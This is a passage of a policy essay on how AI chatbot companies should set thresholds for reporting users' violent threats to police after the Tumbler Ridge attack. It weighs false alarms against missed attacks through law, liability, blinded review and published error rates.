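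We can't learn much from either example about attacks like Tumbler Ridge. The farmer had allegedly talked about killing a particular child, and stalking is normally aimed at a particular person. Police who receive such a report know whom to protect and can warn that person or keep the suspect away. When a user has named nobody, officers can do little except watch, question or disarm the user. Referrals could work well when the target is known and badly when no one has been named, so a single total for both would not show whether the looser criteria are preventing mass attacks.

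## Ways to judge a threshold by both kinds of error

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's current threshold is better than its old one, because OpenAI and the police hold most of the evidence. Several laws govern when a company may or must report a threat, but they provide little information about how often companies get these decisions wrong.

### What the law allows or requires

| Law | Trigger | What the company does |
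|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | It believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay | May give the messages to a government body |
| PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses | An emergency threatens someone's life, health or security | May tell a person who needs the information, and must then inform the user in writing without delay |
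| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | It becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety | Must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Content gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | Must publish its criteria for notifying police, if it has any |

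The American test used to be stricter. In 2001 a company needed a reasonable belief that the danger was immediate. A year later Congress dropped the word "immediate" and required only a good-faith belief, which an honest but careless employee can have. The permission covers disclosures only to American authorities, which may help explain why OpenAI sent its information about the Brazilian farmer to the FBI. It is also unsettled whether the Act applies to chatbots, and if it doesn't, companies don't need its permission.

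PIPEDA's written notice is unusual, and it is useful because a user who learns of a referral can complain about it, which reveals some false alarms. But a notice could also warn someone who really is planning an attack.

Article 18 requires reports only from hosting services, which store information at a user's request. ChatGPT keeps conversations so that users can return to them, which looks like hosting. But people mainly use it for the replies, which OpenAI's own model writes, so a court could decide that the storage is incidental. Even if the duty covers chatbots, its wording is hard to apply to rare disasters. A company must report a suspicion that a crime "is likely to take place", and hardly any flagged user is likely to attack anyone. A strict reading would therefore seldom require a referral, though a looser one could require it whenever a reviewer felt uneasy. The duty also begins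 only once the company becomes aware of something suspicious, so it doesn't reach a company that never checks conversations.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack, would require each large chatbot operator to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish a version of it. The plan would have to describe "the criteria and processes, if any" that the operator uses to decide whether to notify police, but the bill would not prescribe when to notify them. If the operator has notified police, the plan would also have to give the number of notifications, the name of each police force and the circumstances.

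"If any" means that a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The public version must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Companies may also withhold confidential technical or commercial information, and some will probably argue that this includes how they score conversations. Readers would therefore get a description of the threshold and a count of referrals, but not the number of users reviewed, what the police found, or how many attackers the company missed. Regulations could fix this without Parliament rewriting the bill, because they could add "any other information" to the plans.

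If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill does require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The decision rule favours this kind of graded response when a threat is improbable.

A company that breaks the law could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The maximum fine for disobeying the Commission's orders is C$20 million or 5 per cent. A company avoids both if it shows that it exercised due diligence. *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* (McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as taking all reasonable measures to prevent the breach. The defence calls for an ex ante evaluation, which judges those measures by what could be known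 before the breach. It also favours companies that keep good records, because they have to prove what they did.

The bill is before the House of Commons heritage committee. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that one day of public testimony remained on 5 December and that the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who cited the government's estimate that setting up the regulator and its rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. The first safety plans are therefore unlikely to appear before 2028.

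### How liability moves the threshold

A company that wants to minimise its own costs sets its threshold by the share of each harm it pays for. Suppose an attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and a referral prevents one attack in ten. The best threshold is then about 1 per cent. The shares below are invented.

| Share of a miss the company pays for | Share of a false alarm it pays for | Cheapest threshold for the company |
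|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | Refer anyone who might conceivably attack |
| 0% | 100% | Refer nobody |

The threshold depends more on the ratio between the payments than on their size. Halving both leaves it unchanged, while making only false alarms cheap lowers it tenfold. Staff time and bad publicity would keep a real company away from the extremes in the last two rows.

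American law on child abuse comes close to the fourth row. Doctors, teachers and many other professionals can face penalties for failing to report suspected abuse and have immunity for reports they make in good faith. In 2022 child protection agencies investigated or assessed about 3.1 million children and identified roughly 560,000 of them, or 18 per cent, as victims. Not all the other reports were mistakes, since real abuse can be hard to prove, but the people who made them had little reason to worry about being wrong. Without immunity, a teacher might stay silent for fear of a lawsuit. A narrower immunity could protect a company only if it had followed its published criteria and checked for an innocent explanation.

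In a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, Hannaford (2026) argues that Bill C-34 would also push companies towards over-reporting. Severe penalties and unclear duties would give them powerful incentives to "retain more, monitor more, disclose more". The general point is sound, but the bill has no penalty for failing to call the police. Hannaford also reads the crisis provision as requiring companies to refer conversations to crisis services, but it only requires the chatbot to direct the user to one.

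The argument is stronger for interruptions. A company could pay millions for failing to interrupt a dangerous conversation, but nothing in the chatbot duties penalises it for interrupting thousands of novelists. It would also have to check what every user writes. The law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), notes that operators would have no duty to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can't respond to a threat that its software hasn't recognised. Software could check a conversation without storing it or showing it to an employee, so the loss of privacy depends largely on what the regulations require.

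Hannaford also objects that referrals could give police private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for an internet customer's identity even when the provider was willing to hand it over. But the police had asked for the information in that case, which differs from a company reporting a threat on its own initiative. A law that forced companies to report might be easier to challenge than one that merely allowed it. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, includes protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake.

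### The Hand formula

Negligence law could in principle weigh both errors. The Hand formula, which set the 10 per cent threshold in the Duluth experiment, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause, an owner who skips the precaution is negligent when

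B < PL

The burden of a referral is the expected harm to a harmless user, (1 − p)F, and the loss the referral avoids is pqH. The Hand formula then becomes the decision rule for referrals, and a company is negligent if it fails to refer someone above the best threshold.

This only works if courts count the harm to users as part of the burden. In a typical case, the defendant pays for the precaution and so has reason to tell the court what it costs. But when a chatbot company's precaution puts a harmless man in custody for weeks, the company loses almost nothing, and he is not in court to describe the harm. The majority in *Tarasoff* did consider unnecessary warnings, but accepted them as justified by the lives that warnings might save, without estimating how many warnings would be unnecessary.

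The other difficulty is that jurors judge in hindsight. The invented company's 1,006 users had a 0.6 per cent probability of attack, so with a threshold of 1 per cent, staying silent about one of them is reasonable. A juror who knows about the attack and puts the earlier probability at 2 per cent would hold the company negligent. Both probabilities are very low, and no juror could reliably tell them apart by reading one conversation. Courts need evidence about similar users, which companies would have to start collecting before anyone sues.

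### Recording reasons and probabilities

The simplest step is to have reviewers write down, before they know the outcome, how likely they think an attack is, what they expect a referral to achieve, and why they chose one response over another. A time stamp and a locked file would stop anyone from changing the record later.

David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts against what happened. The forecasts were very good, and the analysts erred mostly by giving probabilities closer to 50 per cent than their knowledge justified. An agency that has measured this kind of error can correct for it.

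Mass attacks are too rare for the same check. A reviewer who gives each of 500 users a 0.2 per cent chance of attacking should expect one attack, and seeing none or two would prove very little. Reviewers could also predict more common events, such as whether a user will return with a new account or whether police will find a weapon. Accuracy on those questions would not guarantee accuracy about attacks, but if a reviewer's predictions about weapons were badly wrong, there would be less reason to trust their predictions about attacks.

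Companies may fear that a jury will hold these records against them, as mock jurors did in Viscusi's experiments. Aviation has dealt with a similar fear through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. American pilots and controllers can use it to report mistakes, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Unlike immunity for referrals, this protection rewards people for revealing their own errors rather than someone else's.

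### Reviewing files with the outcomes hidden

After a miss, investigators usually open one file and already know how the story ends. A blinded review would go differently:

1. An independent body takes the attacker's file as it stood on the day of the decision. It adds perhaps 49 files about users whom the software scored as similarly dangerous in the same months and who, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody.
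2. It removes names and everything that anyone learned later.
3. Several experienced reviewers separately read all 50 files, estimate the probability of an attack in each and choose a response.
4. The body reveals the outcomes only after collecting every answer.

If the reviewers would have referred the attacker and only two or three of the others, the company probably misapplied its threshold. If they would have referred the attacker and 40 others, they are proposing a lower threshold, and someone should ask what the downsides of those 40 referrals would have been. If the attacker's file doesn't stand out from the others, it makes little sense to blame the original reviewer.

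A Norwegian study of breast cancers that appeared between screenings shows why the blinding matters. Radiologists who knew about the cancer classified many more of the earlier scans as missed cancers than radiologists who read the same scans mixed in with normal ones.

A famous attacker's messages would be hard to disguise for a blind review. Companies could avoid this by sending a random sample of closed cases for blind review every month, so that some files would already have a second opinion if the user later attacked someone. Bill C-34 would not open the files to outside researchers. Accredited researchers could request the data behind a safety plan, but the inventory of available data excludes conversations with users. The Commission's inspectors would have wider powers to demand information.

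A company can also measure its misses without waiting for an attack, by mixing invented threats in with real conversations. Undercover investigators tested American airports this way in 2015 and reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Tests can also measure false alarms if they include harmless cases. In a 2023 study of 552 people who read scans for Britain's breast screening programme, readers found about 90 per cent of the cancers in a difficult test set and cleared about 76 per cent of the normal scans. Invented threats may not resemble real ones, so good results would be less informative than bad ones.

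### Following up referred and unreferred users

To learn what referrals do to people, somebody has to find out what happened to a random sample of referred users, including how many the police visited, searched, detained or charged, and how many lost a job. Tests can't show this. A fairly small sample is enough. If 5 per cent of referred users suffer serious harm without ever being charged, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate between about 2 and 8 per cent.

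Misses are much harder to find this way. Human reviewers at the invented company clear about 99,000 flagged users, two of whom are attackers, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 2 per cent chance of including either. Matching the whole group against court records would work better, as would sampling heavily from users just below the threshold and looking for more common outcomes such as convictions for assault.

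US Customs has done a version of this by examining random samples of travellers whom its officers would otherwise have let through. If inspectors find contraband on one in 500 of them, the agency can estimate how much it usually misses. It could not learn this by examining only the people it already suspects.

Even a complete follow-up would leave q unknown, because nobody can see what a referred user would have done without the referral. Comparing stricter and more lenient reviewers can help estimate it. In Illinois, child protection cases went to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators removed children from home more readily than others. The economist Joseph Doyle (2007) used this to study borderline cases, where the child's removal depended on which investigator took the case. Those children, especially older ones, tended to do better at home, with less delinquency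 and higher earnings.

Doyle's result concerns the cases that would be decided differently if the threshold moved, and anyone setting a threshold needs to know about those cases. A chatbot company could assign flagged conversations to reviewers at random at almost no cost, then compare what happens to users whose conversations went to strict reviewers with what happens to those whose conversations went to lenient ones. With about 800 referrals a year, OpenAI would need several years of data to learn much about assaults, and could learn nothing about mass attacks.

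### Publishing both errors together

Britain's breast screening programme already presents both errors to the women who bear them. In 2012 an independent panel estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 prevents about 43 deaths from breast cancer and leads doctors to diagnose about 129 cancers that would never have caused harm. The health service then told women in its invitation leaflet that screening finds about three such cancers for each life it saves. Researchers still dispute the figures, but women can at least use them to compare the two errors.

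Police in England and Wales publish how many people they stop and search, and the outcomes. In a typical recent year, officers took no further action after roughly seven in ten stops. These figures are valuable, but they don't measure how many armed people the police failed to stop.

Publishing can accompany a real improvement. In the late 1990s US Customs began collecting better data on searches of air travellers, gave officers more specific criteria and required supervisors to approve more searches. By 2000 it was searching about 75 per cent fewer people, and the share of searches that found contraband had risen from under 5 to over 13 per cent. Several changes happened together, so the data collection may explain only part of the improvement. More smugglers could also have got through even though a larger share of searches succeeded.

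For a chatbot company, a useful report would put the following side by side for the same period:

- users monitored, conversations reviewed and users referred
- referred users whom police charged, cleared or detained, with a separate count for cases nobody could resolve
- users the company reviewed but did not refer who were later convicted of serious violence
- attackers whose conversations the software never flagged

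Unresolved cases should have their own count. Otherwise, a company could count every referral not followed by an attack as a success, while its critics could count the same referrals as false alarms.

### Setting review dates in advance

Medical researchers learned long ago not to stop a trial just because the latest results look striking. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test the data five times at the usual 5 per cent level, they have about a 14 per cent chance of wrongly declaring that it works. They therefore fix the dates of their checks beforehand and require stronger evidence at each check than they would for a single test.

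If a company reconsiders its threshold after every publicised death, only one kind of error ever prompts a review. It would do better to commit to a review every six months and state in advance what results would lead it to change the threshold. An attack between reviews could still justify an immediate repair if it exposed a software failure or an overlooked type of threat, but it would not by itself justify acting on weaker evidence against everyone.

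### What people have asked for

British Columbia wants AI companies to have a duty to report violent content to police. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed Bill C-34 but objected that it lacks this requirement, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports. The victims' families are asking American courts to recognise a similar duty to report. Much would depend on the wording, because a duty to report "violent content", read literally, would cover crime fiction.

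Privacy regulators have focused on other questions. Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, called for modern privacy laws after finding that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train ChatGPT. Global News reported that Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, asked whether the chatbot had manipulated or coerced the Tumbler Ridge attacker or had just planted a seed, a question nobody can answer from a count of referrals.

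A second bill, C-36, would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner to the Digital Safety Commission. The Law Bytes podcast episode *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada’s Privacy Commissioner* reports widespread concern about this among privacy experts. One regulator for both safety and privacy could weigh misses against false alarms, while two separate regulators might each see only some of these errors. But a single regulator would also face pressure after a publicised death, and no independent privacy regulator would be left to push back. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes how the digital-rights group OpenMedia asked MPs to make the Commission more independent and build protection of rights into the safety plans.

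The RCMP does not seem to have taken a public position on where the threshold should be. OpenAI has so far favoured its own discretion, with flexible criteria and control over what a report contains. The committee has heard little about either. MediaPolicy.ca describes hearings that centred on a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, lists the same topics in his own testimony, along with the many decisions the bill leaves to regulation. The minister, Marc Miller, did mention Tumbler Ridge in support of the bill, so an attack with known victims is helping to pass a law whose rules on reports to police have attracted little scrutiny.

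### Objections to openness

Published criteria could help attackers avoid detection, since someone who reads that reviewers look for a target and a date can leave them out. This is a good reason to keep detection methods secret, including the phrases and patterns that trigger a flag. It is a weaker reason to hide the general standard, which OpenAI has already published. It is no reason to hide error rates, because knowing that 30 per cent of referrals ended without charges doesn't help anyone plan an attack.

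Follow-up is intrusive too. Asking the police about users whom reviewers had cleared would amount to referring them. An independent statistics office could instead match account details with criminal records and return only totals, so that neither the company nor the police learned what had happened to any individual. Some users would still reasonably object to being checked because they once wrote a violent story. The company could reduce the intrusion by following up only a sample, deleting the data afterwards and stopping once the results were precise enough to settle the question.

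Bereaved parents may find it beside the point that a company's threshold produced an acceptable number of misses. They want to know what the employees read, who decided against calling the police and whether anyone could have saved their child. In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructs individual crashes in detail and publishes its findings. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can explain a death without deciding who should pay. British Columbia's planned inquiry, which Global News says will look at the role of AI, could give the Tumbler Ridge families a similar account.

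A harmless person who has spent weeks in custody has similar questions, but no inquiry will be held to answer them. Under PIPEDA, such people at least get written notice that a company reported them. The company could also tell them which messages led to the referral, once the police have finished, and correct its records if it was wrong.
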